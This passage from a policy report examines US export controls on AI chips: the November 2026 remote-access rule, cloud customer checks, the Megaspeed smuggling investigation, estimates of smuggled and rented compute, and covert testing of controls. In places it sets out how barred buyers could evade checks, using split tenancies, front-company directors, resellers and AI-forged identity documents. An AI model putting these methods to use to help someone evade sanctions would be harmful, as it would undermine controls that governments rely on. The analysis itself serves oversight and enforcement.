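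Law firms describe the counting differently. Katten advises data centres to track compute for each group of related customers, which suggests that 14 unrelated Chinese companies could each rent 750 chips. WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that companies covered by the rule receive at a data centre, which suggests adding all of it together. On that reading, Ternhill would have to learn that its tenants were renting for Chinese companies, but not that they were all renting for the same one. BIS should settle the question before it finishes the rule.

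The developer could also spread its tenants over 14 unconnected data centres. No operator would see more than 750 chips, and the sites might not count as linked unless they shared the work. Egan and Heim suggested that providers compare customer information to catch this. A technique called private set intersection lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. The providers would have to compare owners and payment accounts as well as company names, because the 14 tenants would have different names. They would also need official guidance that sharing the information does not break competition law.

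### Privacy and cost

Customers worry that checks will expose confidential work. Egan and Heim's scheme limits this risk because providers can check chip-hours, cluster size and ownership without opening a customer's files. The scheme still collects home addresses and identity numbers, which need protection from theft and misuse. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that European privacy law protects individuals' data more strictly than companies', so information about owners will be harder to share than information about compute.

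Section 744.24 requires a data centre to give its chip supplier information about its customers, which is a concern because the supplier may also sell to the data centre's competitors. An independent auditor could examine the customer list and report only whether any customers have owners in the listed countries, though BIS would have to accept such a report. Malaysian operators with confidentiality agreements would probably need to renegotiate them.

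Egan and Heim expected a cloud scheme to cost far less than banking checks because so few customers would reach the threshold. Critics of banking checks object to their cost, which Egan and Heim put at $40.7 billion for American financial institutions in 2022. If a thorough check of a cloud customer costs $50,000, the figure assumed earlier for chip buyers, it adds 0.1 per cent to the cost of a $50 million training run.

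The November rule is likely to cost more per dollar of compute because its limit is much lower. To find groups of customers that together exceed it, data centres have to ask smaller customers about their ownership, and most of them will be innocent. A provider can keep the cost down by automatically checking every customer against company registers and sanctions lists, and using interviews and accountants only for large customers or accounts that appear connected.

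### Foreign rivals and American jurisdiction

Egan and Heim warned that if the United States acted alone, customers who valued privacy might move to providers in countries with lighter rules. This was a serious weakness of a scheme that applied only to American cloud companies. Section 744.24 reduces it by attaching the duty to the chips. A Malaysian provider with Nvidia servers must follow the same limit as an American one, so a Chinese customer gains nothing by switching between them.

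Chinese customers could still turn to providers that use Huawei's chips, and the rule gives those providers a selling point. How many customers will move depends on how many chips Huawei can make and how well those chips perform. Customers with no connection to the listed countries have less reason to leave, although they will have to answer more questions.

China's government objects to the rule itself. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. The United States does tell a data centre in one foreign country which customers from another it may serve. BIS answers that the new control is "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA. US export rules have long applied to American technology after it leaves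 the country, and a data centre that rejects the conditions can buy other chips.

That answer is more convincing for a new shipment than for chips a data centre already owns. The owner may have bought them lawfully, with no condition about remote customers, but BIS now treats a new rental contract as a transfer. WilmerHale doubts that the 2018 Act clearly gives BIS this power. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. If Congress passed that bill, the rule would have a much stronger basis in American law, but foreign governments could still object to its reach.

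## How well cloud providers catch false customers

Nobody appears to have published a covert test of how many cloud providers accept customers with invented identities, so the share of false customers who get through is unknown. GAO's undercover tests concerned radioactive material. The closest evidence comes from fraud cases, an experiment on firms that set up companies, studies of forged identity documents, and the checks that Nvidia and two governments made on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

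### Customers who did not mean to pay

The false cloud customers who have reached American courts mostly wanted free computing power, not AI models. Charles Parks, of Nebraska, pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024. According to federal prosecutors in Brooklyn, he opened accounts with two large providers in 2021 under several names and through his own companies. He persuaded the providers to raise his limits and let him pay later, then used more than $3.5 million worth of computing to mine cryptocurrency worth nearly $1 million. In a similar case in 2019, prosecutors in Seattle charged a Singaporean, Ho Jun Jia, with opening accounts in the name of a Californian game developer. They said he had briefly been one of Amazon Web Services' largest users by volume of data.

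At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, $3.5 million would rent 752 H100s for about 11 weeks. Parks therefore got roughly as much computing as the November 2026 rule lets a Chinese company rent without a licence, but for a shorter time. His providers questioned him about odd usage and unpaid bills, and he deflected their questions. A barred AI developer would probably pay on time, so its providers would not see unpaid bills, the warning sign they have most reason to follow up.

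### Asking for an anonymous company

A cloud provider that asks for proof of incorporation relies partly on whoever set the company up. Under international standards, firms that set up companies should establish who the real owner is. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested these firms by posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries and published the results in a 2012 paper and a 2014 book, *Global Shell Games*.

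The researchers varied the emails at random. A baseline version came from a customer in a low-risk country, while others hinted at corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned the international rules, or offered extra money to avoid them. Firms did not ask for proper identification in 48 per cent of their replies, and in 22 per cent they did not ask for any identity document. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the rules did not improve compliance, and offering extra money made it worse. Firms answered fewer of the emails that hinted at corruption, but those that did answer were less likely to demand certified documents.

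A customer can simply keep asking. If replies are independent, the chance that at least one of three firms does not ask for proper identification is

1 − 0.52^3 ≈ 86 per cent.

The percentages cover only replies, and many firms never replied, perhaps because they were suspicious or simply ignored the email. The researchers also stopped before buying, so some firms might have asked for documents later. The data are also old. Several countries have since tightened their rules, and Britain has required new company directors to verify their identity since November 2025.

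A firm that sells companies for a few hundred dollars also has much less to spend on checks than a provider negotiating a $10 million contract. The experiment is better evidence about the documents a cloud provider receives than about how carefully the provider checks its customers.

### Identity documents made with AI

Providers can ask a customer's director or owner for a photograph of their passport and a short video of their face. Software then checks the document and compares the face in the video with the passport photo. Generative AI has made convincing forgeries cheaper, but there is little evidence on how often they pass these checks.

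In February 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that an image bought from a website selling AI-generated identity documents had passed the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2025 Borys Musielak, a Polish investor, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to make a copy of his own passport in about five minutes, and said most automated checks would probably accept it. Neither case shows how often forgeries succeed, since one was a single success and the other was mainly a prediction. The US Treasury's financial crime unit warned in November 2024 that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, but these reports include only the forgeries that banks notice.

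Tests of detection software are more systematic. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, which Nuria Chandra and colleagues published in 2025, collected fakes that had circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of how well detectors separate real from fake, open-source detectors scored 45 per cent lower for images and 50 per cent lower for video than they had on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, though not as well as human forensic analysts. The fakes came largely from social media, so the results may not carry over to passport photographs, but they suggest that a detector's advertised accuracy can go out of date quickly.

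Making identity-checking software stricter would cause it to reject more honest customers. The US General Services Administration, which buys technology for the federal government, tested five commercial identity-checking products on nearly 4,000 volunteers. The products wrongly rejected between about 10 and 50 per cent of genuine attempts.

The chip in a modern passport is a better defence. It holds the owner's details and photograph with a digital signature from the issuing country. A phone can read the chip and verify the signature in seconds, and an AI-generated picture of a passport has no signature to verify. But many driving licences and identity cards have no chip, and even with one, the provider still has to confirm that the person on camera is real and matches the photograph.

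A front company can pass an identity check without forged documents by hiring a director who shows his own face and a genuine passport. Among large customers, forged documents are probably a smaller danger than real people acting for somebody else.

### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed was a registered company with real executives and a lot of money. According to Shilov's summary of a New York Times investigation, *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, it began in 2023 as a Singapore unit created by 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company with state investors. Alice Huang, who was little known in the industry, led Megaspeed and committed it to buying $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips within a year. She is not related to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

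By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data cited by Thairath Online. More than half were Blackwells, then Nvidia's latest generation. Megaspeed ran data centres in both countries and rented chips to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. US rules allowed such rentals at the time.

US authorities suspect that some of the chips themselves went to China. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports that officials noticed Megaspeed was importing more hardware than its disclosed data centres could hold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, interprets Bloomberg's reporting to mean that the Malaysian data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than Megaspeed had imported. At the average price, even 20,000 chips would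 be worth nearly $680 million.

Electricity gives a rough idea of the size of business that these purchases implied. At 1.25 kilowatts for each H100, the figure used earlier, 136,000 chips would need

136,000 × 1.25 = 170,000 kW, or 170 megawatts,

before cooling, and Blackwell chips draw more. The gap could have an innocent explanation, such as servers waiting in storage, but Megaspeed could have shown those to inspectors.

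### What Nvidia's checks reported

Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times for *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* that Nvidia's compliance team had found Megaspeed to be wholly owned and run by a company based outside China, with no Chinese shareholders. He said that Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's facilities several times and found no evidence of diversion, and that Megaspeed was running "a small commercial cloud". The Times's reporters followed business listings to a data centre and shopping mall in Malaysia, a nearly empty office in Singapore and a run-down shopfront outside Kuala Lumpur.

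If Rizzo's description was accurate, it should have worried Nvidia, because a small cloud company has no obvious use for $2 billion worth of chips, or about 59,000 at the average price above.

The ownership finding may also have been correct but incomplete. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks through public records, describes a web of ultimate beneficial owners who may have ties to China. An immediate parent outside China doesn't rule out such ties. Formal titles also don't always show who is in charge. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that Alice Huang was director and managing director from March to November 2023. She was still present when BIS inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, and Singapore's police concluded that she had given them inaccurate information to play down her role.

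Jensen Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that the inspections had been incomplete. Some of the servers were still in boxes, and "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", he said, according to The Korea Times. In June 2025, after the inspections, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on a list of customers to whom Nvidia would not sell, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Yet Rizzo's statement came several months later, and in November 2025 Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China.

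Nvidia's statements may have been literally true, because inspectors who cannot open the boxes cannot tell whether servers are missing from them. But the refusal was a serious warning sign, and the public statements left it out. Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* records Senator Elizabeth Warren accusing Huang of lying when he said he had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips. Huang replied that his statements had been truthful, and testified that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still investigating.

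Undisclosed conflicts of interest can also weaken customer checks. If an executive doesn't report a personal relationship with someone connected to a buyer, compliance staff can't take it into account when they review the sale.

### Three years of investigations

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed together on 24 June, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

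Singapore had been investigating separately since February 2025, and its home affairs ministry says it learned of the American interest only on the day of that inspection. Megaspeed and other companies had shipped servers through Singapore to Malaysia. The police needed foreign records to find out whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to what the companies had declared. The Straits Times reports that Super Micro, which supplied servers, gave "limited cooperation", and that repeated requests to US authorities for help with the company produced little.

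In February 2026 the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for the inaccurate information and barred her from returning. In November they were still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom had been in Singapore since the inquiry began. Malaysia is also investigating a Megaspeed subsidiary.

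Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has claimed that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to Mint's *Jensen Huang controversy*. It has also threatened to sue Bloomberg and hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. A joint statement from the Commerce and Justice Departments on 16 November 2026 announced no charges against the company.

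### The blacklisting

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced computing products. Suppliers now need a licence to send them US-controlled goods, and the department will probably refuse it. The six include Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix, as well as Swiftdata, MSFusion and Apex Enterprise Solutions, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. A seller who searched only for "Megaspeed" would miss these four companies.

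The listing came more than two years after the investigation could have begun and 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained publicly about the delay. He also asked whether Nvidia knew its client and whether it had been selling to "what were obviously pass-through shell companies", according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

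Lawyers may still argue over whether the listing covers Nvidia's chips, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, points out that the listing lacks the usual footnote extending such bans to foreign-made goods that contain US technology. BIS rejects his reading and says that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made, as Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports.

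### Servers in Shanghai

The most specific reported trail to China starts with another Singapore cloud company, Aperia. According to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*, Aperia bought 22 Dell servers containing Nvidia's H800 chips, which later turned up at Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing, a company founded by Alice Huang. Bloomberg matched the serial numbers with a source familiar with Dell's sale. Megaspeed had shown investors a picture of the planned Shanghai facility in 2024.

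It is unclear how the servers got there or whether Alice Huang was involved. Aperia denies wrongdoing, and its chief executive has pleaded not guilty in Singapore to defrauding server suppliers. Dell stopped selling to Aperia in February 2025, the month he was arrested, because of concerns about diversion.

Aperia had been an official Nvidia Cloud Partner. A server maker might reasonably have taken that status as a sign that Nvidia had vetted the company, much as the suppliers in GAO's tests trusted a licence.

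### Renting through resellers

Chinese organisations under US restrictions have also obtained computing power through intermediaries, often legally. The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that iFlytek, a speech-recognition company on the Entity List, was renting access to Nvidia's A100 chips. In August 2024 Reuters found public tender documents in which at least 11 Chinese state-linked organisations sought restricted American chips or cloud services. Some of the organisations named Amazon Web Services as the provider but bought through Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University, for example, spent about $28,000 on an account with access to A100s and H100s.

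Neither report established that the customer had lied to anyone. Amazon's direct customer was the intermediary. At the $50,000 assumed earlier, a thorough customer check would have cost more than Shenzhen University's whole purchase.

The largest known arrangements are far bigger. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was working with a company called Aolani Cloud to use 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. The chips were worth about $2.5 billion, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). Aolani said at the time that it was operating about $100 million worth of hardware. The chips would stay in Malaysia, according to The Decoder. Nobody appears to have alleged that ByteDance used a false identity, and customer checks could hardly have missed that it was the customer. The deal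 is roughly a hundred times the limit in the November 2026 rule, so it would now need a licence.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Much of that use was lawful before November, but large rentals now need permission. This gives Chinese developers a stronger reason to hide their identity by renting through a reseller, so providers may meet false customers more often than the earlier cases suggest.

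### How many alarms are false

As with chip buyers, even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when false customers are rare. Suppose that a provider has 100,000 customers, of whom 50 are false, and that its check catches 90 per cent of false customers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. It flags

0.9 × 50 = 45 false customers and 0.01 × 99,950 ≈ 1,000 honest ones.

Now suppose it applies the same check only to its 500 largest customers, of whom ten are false. All these numbers are invented.

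| | All 100,000 customers | 500 large customers |
|---|---|---|
| False customers | 50 | 10 |
| Caught | 45 | 9 |
| Missed | 5 | 1 |
| Honest customers flagged | About 1,000 | About 5 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 4 per cent | 64 per cent |
| Cost of a $50,000 review for each alarm | $52 million | $700,000 |

The provider would spend about $1.2 million for each false customer it caught if it reviewed all its accounts, and about $78,000 if it reviewed only the large ones. Nobody knows how many false customers there are, but the case for reviewing large customers does not depend on their number. If just one of the 500 were false, the provider would have only about six alarms to investigate.

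A 1 per cent error rate is probably optimistic for automated identity checks. If the software wrongly flagged 10 per cent of honest customers, about the best result in the General Services Administration's test, a provider with nearly 100,000 honest customers and 50 false ones would have nearly 10,000 false alarms. If better forgeries also cut the share of false customers caught from 90 to 50 per cent, the provider would catch 25 instead of 45 and still have to clear the same number of honest customers.

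Suppose a cheap second check of the flagged customers catches 90 per cent of the false ones and clears 95 per cent of the honest ones. The provider is left with about 41 false customers and 50 honest ones, few enough for staff to telephone. The second check has to use different evidence, such as the source of payment, because running the same passport photograph through another program might only repeat the first program's mistake.

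### Large contracts and small accounts

A large contract brings in enough money for the provider to interview the customer's managers, trace its owners and funding, and call its clients. The provider can also refuse to supply anything until it gets answers. Nvidia had this leverage over Megaspeed, a customer worth billions, and much of the information it needed was available. Megaspeed's purchases were far too large for a small cloud company, and it would not let inspectors see everything. A provider should decide in advance to stop further supply if a customer refuses an inspection, because sales staff will have a strong incentive to accept excuses once the customer is spending heavily.

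Having an accountant review customers does not work for small accounts, because someone renting one server for a weekend will not wait for the review and the provider would lose money on it. Automated checks of names against sanctions lists catch only people who use their real names, and photographs of identity cards are getting easier to fake. Provider staff also have little reason to look closely at any single account.

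Limiting how many chips a new account can use is more reliable, because the limit works even when the identity check fails. If each new account can rent at most eight H100s, the five false customers missed in the first example have 40 chips in total, while the one missed among the large customers might have 10,000. A developer who wanted 10,000 chips through small accounts would need 1,250 accounts, and would have to open about 12,500 if 90 per cent were detected. AI-generated documents make each attempt cheaper, but the developer would still have to pay for the accounts, and the provider could use the payments to link them.

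The limit protects the provider only if raising it triggers a proper check. Parks got his extra capacity by asking for it.

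## Testing the controls and estimating what gets through

A false buyer who deceives everybody leaves only a valid licence, a paid invoice and a register entry that looks accurate. An authority that counts the smugglers it has caught therefore learns little about how many it has missed. If arrests double, smuggling may have grown, or the authority may have hired more investigators.

### Finding what the checks missed

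Covert tests avoid this problem because the testers invent the false buyers and know how many there were. GAO could count how many of its invented companies got licences. But a test measures only how often a deception succeeds. If one false buyer in ten gets through, there could be one successful smuggler a year or a hundred, depending on how many try. Testers also don't have accomplices among a seller's senior staff, as prosecutors allege the smugglers had at Super Micro.

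An authority can instead compare the chips a company has bought with the chips it has installed. Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed imported, according to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The comparison leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, but doesn't show where they were.

Electricity use is a much coarser measure. Suppose a region's data centres draw 500 megawatts, and officials can estimate the declared chips' power needs to within 5 per cent. The margin of error is 25 megawatts, enough for 20,000 H100s at 1.25 kilowatts each, so a smaller diversion would not show up in the regional total. Power readings also miss chips that never reached a data centre.

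Customs records can reveal diversion on a larger scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the American smuggling cases, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 11,000 to 14,000 servers. China's figure may be more complete because selling these chips is legal there, so importers have less to hide. Epoch claims only that the data are consistent with smuggling. The gap could also arise because the two countries classified, valued or dated the same shipments differently.

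Searching for individual shipments finds far less. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, together worth about $13.4 million. In about six months of Chinese government records, it found universities and research institutes buying just 56 restricted chips. It counted only chips that the documents named, and expected the true totals to be much higher.

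Insiders sometimes reveal smuggling that customs forms don't show. In mid-2024 The Information interviewed people from eight smuggling networks, each of which gave evidence of deals worth more than $100 million, according to Allen's written testimony to the House science committee. The same outlet reported in December 2024 that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied serial numbers onto other machines. Commerce Department inspectors allegedly encountered the same trick a year later in the Super Micro case. Tips are uneven, however, because they come from networks where somebody is angry, frightened or hoping for a reward, and a competitor may send in a false one.

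Prosecutions produce the most detailed evidence, and catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. But prosecutions are slow, and American prosecutors have trouble reaching people who stay abroad.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in western China. Its reporters relied on investment approvals, tenders and company filings. Those documents showed how many chips the companies wanted, which could be far more than they obtained.

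In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated how many AI chips were smuggled in 2024. Its researchers ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with uncertain inputs drawn at random. The inputs included the number of front companies and the size of their orders. The modelled routes included shell companies that bought small lots from resellers and real cloud companies that sent on part of what they bought. The median estimate was 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

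As a rough check, CNAS looked at three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. That looks close to the model's figure, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they don't have or list the same chips twice.

Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate is larger, at 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This unit measures chips by their peak speed relative to an H100, so a B200 counts as about 2.5. The estimate averages two calculations, one based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains and one on chips for sale in China.

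A simplified version of the first calculation shows why the range is so wide. The alleged cases on Epoch's list come to about 282,000 H100e, of which Super Micro accounts for 141,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000. Epoch assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers were diverted to China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. Taking the midpoints reduces the total to about 191,000. Epoch also assumes that reports are about 80 per cent accurate, which leaves 153,000, and that only about a quarter of smuggling has come to light:

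153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e.

Multiplying midpoints only approximates the result of Epoch's simulation, which gives a median of about 530,000 for this calculation. The same arithmetic would give about 190,000 if 80 per cent of smuggling had been detected, and about 1.5 million if only 10 per cent had. These nearly match the ends of Epoch's range, 180,000 and 1.6 million, so most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Nobody has measured that rate for chips, and Epoch based its estimate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

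The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, and gives a median of about 700,000 chips. The two calculations agree, but this is weaker evidence because they are not fully independent. Some cases appear in both sets of evidence, and the seller model draws heavily on CNAS.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a newsletter analysis from April 2026, estimated the smuggled total at 452,000 H100e, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Its 2024 figure also comes from CNAS, so the three estimates are not independent. The Super Micro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000, and another large case could change any of these estimates by as much.

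### Licensed, legally bought and rented compute

Smuggled chips are only part of the compute available to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk estimated that they had legally bought about 460,000 H100e from foreign makers, and that Chinese manufacturers had made another 904,000. Most of the legal purchases needed no licence because Nvidia had designed the chips to stay within the limits then in force, so licensed chips are a much smaller group. In January 2026 BIS began considering licences for the H200 case by case, but ChinaTalk left out orders under that policy because nobody had confirmed them. BIS knows how many chips it has licensed for China and could publish the total without naming buyers.

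Some proposed purchases fit none of the usual categories. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis of the November 2026 rule. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. If BIS had approved them, Chinese companies would have owned licensed chips outside China.

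Rented compute is the hardest to count. ChinaTalk's April estimate was about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up known clusters, such as one ByteDance uses through Oracle in Johor, and allowed for undiscovered ones. Many of these rental deals were public because they were legal. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Tencent's $1.2 billion contract with a Japanese provider for 15,000 B200s, and notes that many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia had reserved capacity for five to seven years.

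King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set bounds instead. She started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then subtracted chips that belonged to companies outside the cloud business, went to China or served American frontier developers. That left about 9 million for anyone to rent. Reported deals gave a lower figure of 670,000, which she thought was closer to the truth. The upper figure assumes that Chinese companies rented every available chip, so it reflects how little anyone outside the cloud companies knows. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their computing served Chinese firms, and none would say.

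The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access provides a quarter of China's AI computing, as mentioned earlier, and forecasts that this share will reach a third by the end of 2027, Singh reports. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the quantities as 1 million of 4.6 million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million of 8.8 million in 2027. The institute was still urging Washington to restrict remote access when it made the forecast, so the November rule may have made the 2027 figure too high.

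| Compute used by Chinese companies | Estimate | Range | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled, 2024 only | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | CNAS, June 2025 |
| Smuggled, through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million | ChinaTalk, April 2026 |
| Smuggled, through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Epoch AI, April 2026 |
| Legally bought from foreign makers | 460,000 H100e | 395,000 to 570,000 | ChinaTalk, April 2026 |
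| Rented | 1.03 million H100e | 600,000 to 1.8 million | ChinaTalk, April 2026 |
| Rented | Probably near 670,000 H100e | 670,000 to 9 million | King, May 2026 |
| Rented, in large clusters | 1.2 million H100e | Illustrative only | ChinaTalk, November 2026 |

ChinaTalk's estimate of the share of China's compute that is rented fell from more than a third in April to about a fifth in November, even though its estimate of the amount rented rose. The share fell because the later model has a larger total. The amount rented is therefore a better guide than the share for an official following the effect of the November rule.

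*US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, by Lin, reports that BIS's guidance of 1 December 2026 confirmed the February deadline for some existing providers to get a licence. Their applications should give BIS its first official record of large rentals, which may lead to better figures, although providers that are hiding customers won't apply. BIS could also focus first on a few sites, because ChinaTalk found that three Johor data centres held about 94 per cent of the overseas capacity that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Smaller rentals are harder to see from outside, so the three sites' true share is probably lower.

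### What BIS has to work with

BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025, according to CNAS. The White House asked for $313 million for 2026, and Congress appears to have approved about $235 million. CNAS put the part spent on enforcing export controls at $55 million, and estimated that the smugglers in three reported cases had probably made $140 million in profit.

The bureau has roughly 500 to 600 staff for licensing and enforcement together. In the early 2020s it made between 1,000 and 1,500 foreign inspections a year, covering every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to chemicals. In 2023 a single BIS officer was responsible for Southeast Asia and Australia. ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects the November rule's remote-access limit alone to add about a hundred licence applications a year.

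BIS could still measure smuggling directly with random audits. Tax authorities use the same method, examining a random sample of returns in detail, including ones that look honest. Suppose BIS picks 300 servers at random from manufacturers' sales records, asks to see each one working, and checks its identity with the test described earlier. If six are missing, the best estimate is that 2 per cent of all servers are missing, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 4.3 per cent. Comparing the estimated number of missing servers with the number in known smuggling cases would give a measured detection rate to replace Epoch's assumption.

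The sample should include servers sold inside the United States, because an audit of declared exports alone would have missed everything that Hao Global bought. Tracing the sampled servers would take a long time, since some will have passed through several resellers. If the auditors gave up on those, the estimate would be too low.

### Rewards for informants

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines collected when their original information about smuggling led to a successful case, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have to open a secure reporting site within 120 days of the bill becoming law, and start a formal investigation of any credible report within 60 days. Informants would get an update every 30 days, and their employers could not dismiss or harass them for reporting. Federal employees could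 not claim rewards for doing their jobs.

The Senate has passed the bill and sent it to the House, which does not appear to have voted on it as of early December 2026. Like the Remote Access Security Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress does not pass it by then.

CNAS recommended a programme like this and pointed to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets and has paid informants more than $2.2 billion since 2011. Because each reward is 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty, CNAS calculated that the informants had helped to bring in $7 billion to $22 billion in penalties.

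Rewards may bring in fewer tips about chip smuggling, because they depend on collecting the fine. An employee who reports a large server maker could receive $20 million to $60 million if the penalty were $200 million, which CNAS thinks some of the 2024 cases could have justified. Someone who exposes a front company with an empty bank account might get nothing. BIS could fix this by paying a modest fixed reward whenever a tip leads to the recovery of chips, perhaps from the fund that the bill sets up with money from fines. Packers and drivers, who often see the boxes leave, would then have a reason to call.

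### Three checks that may really be one

Several weak checks can add up to a strong control if each catches things the others miss. Suppose a false buyer has to get past Larkfield Servers' customer check, BIS's licence review and an inspection of the data centre. It passes the first with a probability of 0.2, the second with 0.3 and the third with 0.5. If the checks are independent, it gets past all three with a probability of

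0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03,

or 3 per cent. Now suppose that BIS accepts Larkfield's word that the buyer is genuine, and the inspector accepts BIS's. Anyone who deceives Larkfield then deceives all three, and 20 per cent of false buyers get through. The regime still pays for three checks. If the two later checkers did their own work in half the cases and trusted Larkfield in the rest, the figure would be 11.5 per cent.

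The US Senate found that BIS was short of resources and relied on voluntary compliance by chipmakers, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports. Checks can depend on each other unintentionally. If the seller, the licensing official and the inspector all read the same false lease, their three checks rest on one piece of evidence. It would be better for the seller to trace the money, the official to call the electricity company and the inspector to switch on the machines.

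Testing each check separately would hide the problem, because multiplying the results would still give 3 per cent. The authority has to send some false buyers through the whole process, from the first email to the agreed delivery date.

### A covert testing programme for a chip register

Someone outside the agency that runs the register should authorise the tests, since the agency's managers would otherwise be approving an examination of their own work. In the United States that could be GAO or the Commerce Department's inspector general. Lying to a federal agency is normally a crime, so the testers need written authority that sets out what they may do and for how long. A senior prosecutor should know about each test, or investigators could spend months pursuing a company that doesn't exist. Tests abroad would need the host government's consent.

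The testers should write down what counts as a failure before they begin:

| What they test | Test | The control fails if | Where testers stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| False application | An invented company applies for a licence or a register entry | The authority approves it | At approval, which they report at once |
| Forged licence | An invented buyer shows a seller an altered copy | The seller agrees to deliver without asking the issuer | Before shipment |
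| Diversion | A cooperating owner moves registered chips to another building | The register still shows the old address after an agreed period | The chips stay in the country |
| False cloud customer | An invented company asks for capacity above the threshold | The provider grants access | Before running any work |

Withdrawn applications, like GAO's in Maryland, need a category of their own, because the control worked although no official spotted the false company.

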